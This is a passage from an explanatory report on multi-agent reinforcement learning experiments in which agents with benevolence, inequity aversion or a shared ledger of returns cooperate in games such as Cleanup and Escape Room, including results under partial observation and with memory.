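Agents with benevolence in the policy update earned a return of 416, double that of selfish agents, and ate their apples four times later in the episode on average. When an agent strips a patch, its critic immediately assigns lower values to the other agents' positions, so the action loses credit before the others go hungry. This forecast gives agents an early warning, much as guilt did in Cleanup by comparing past rewards.

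Agents still earned more with true rewards. Benevolent agents earned 657 and SVO agents 744, but in the benevolent groups a single agent took about 560 of the 657. The estimates were weakest in this game because the reward model relied on image features learned for choosing actions, and the rare fine of 50 dominated what it learned.

A control experiment weakens the case that social preferences caused all the gains. Its agents added a multiple of their own trace to their reward and used no information about other agents. They earned 302, and their Nash welfare and poorest agent's return were the highest of any method. Except near the end of an episode, adding an agent's own trace multiplies the value of every reward by the same amount, so it should not change incentives. The improvement must then come from a change in learning unrelated to caring about others.

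### When agents see only part of the map

The look-ahead depends on the critic's value estimates for positions the agent is not in. It helped inequity-averse agents in Cleanup when each agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited every agent to a 15 × 15 window, retuned the methods on two seeds and trained them for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. Groups of five agents earned nothing under these conditions, compared with 1,353 when they could see the whole map.

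Mohamed and colleagues used two controls to trace the failure. Removing the look-ahead while keeping the same weights raised the total from zero to 111. Adding it to agents with true rewards lowered their total to zero, compared with 573 for separately tuned agents without it. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so the look-ahead was harmful. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the critic inaccurately values a window on a part of the map it has not learned to value, so an agent reacts to a gap that does not exist. The look-ahead may not be the whole problem, because removing it restored only a fifth of what the separately tuned agents earned.

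Agents with a memory of earlier steps partly recovered, earning about 400. Agents with benevolence in the policy update did much better, earning about 1,280 without memory, almost the same as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. An occasional misjudgement in the update adds noise to the credit for an action but doesn't penalise the agent for being ahead.

The agents of Wei and colleagues also had 15 × 15 windows, and their forward-looking preference worked. They had memory and only one partner, and they also calculated future rewards from completed episodes, whereas the look-ahead relies on a critic's guess about another agent's position. Using completed episodes requires access to everyone's rewards. The look-ahead avoids this requirement but fails when the critic's guess is poor.

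### What a purely forward view leaves out

An agent that compares only future returns gives its partner no credit for work already done. If one agent has cleaned for 500 steps while the other ate, a utility like Wei and colleagues' then treats them as if they had contributed equally. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that fairness often depends on the history of a process, so a fair policy may need memory. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) adds that remembering everything can be computationally infeasible over long periods, and proposes giving older events less weight, as a reward trace does.

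Escape Room shows why the past matters. In every group that solved it without a longer memory, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, so they always lost 1 while the other two gained 10. A trace that restarts each episode can't capture this repeated inequality, and neither can a look-ahead that stops at the end of the episode.

Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, so that further gains to an agent that had been ahead counted for less. With this record, all the agents in groups of five with inequity aversion took turns at the lever in all eight runs, and the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

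The loss came from poor coordination. The ledger gave agents a reason to share the burden but no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time, apparently without regard to the others. If agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three will pull 18 per cent of the time, which is what the researchers observed. Giving the agents a shared ledger of true returns hardly changed the total.
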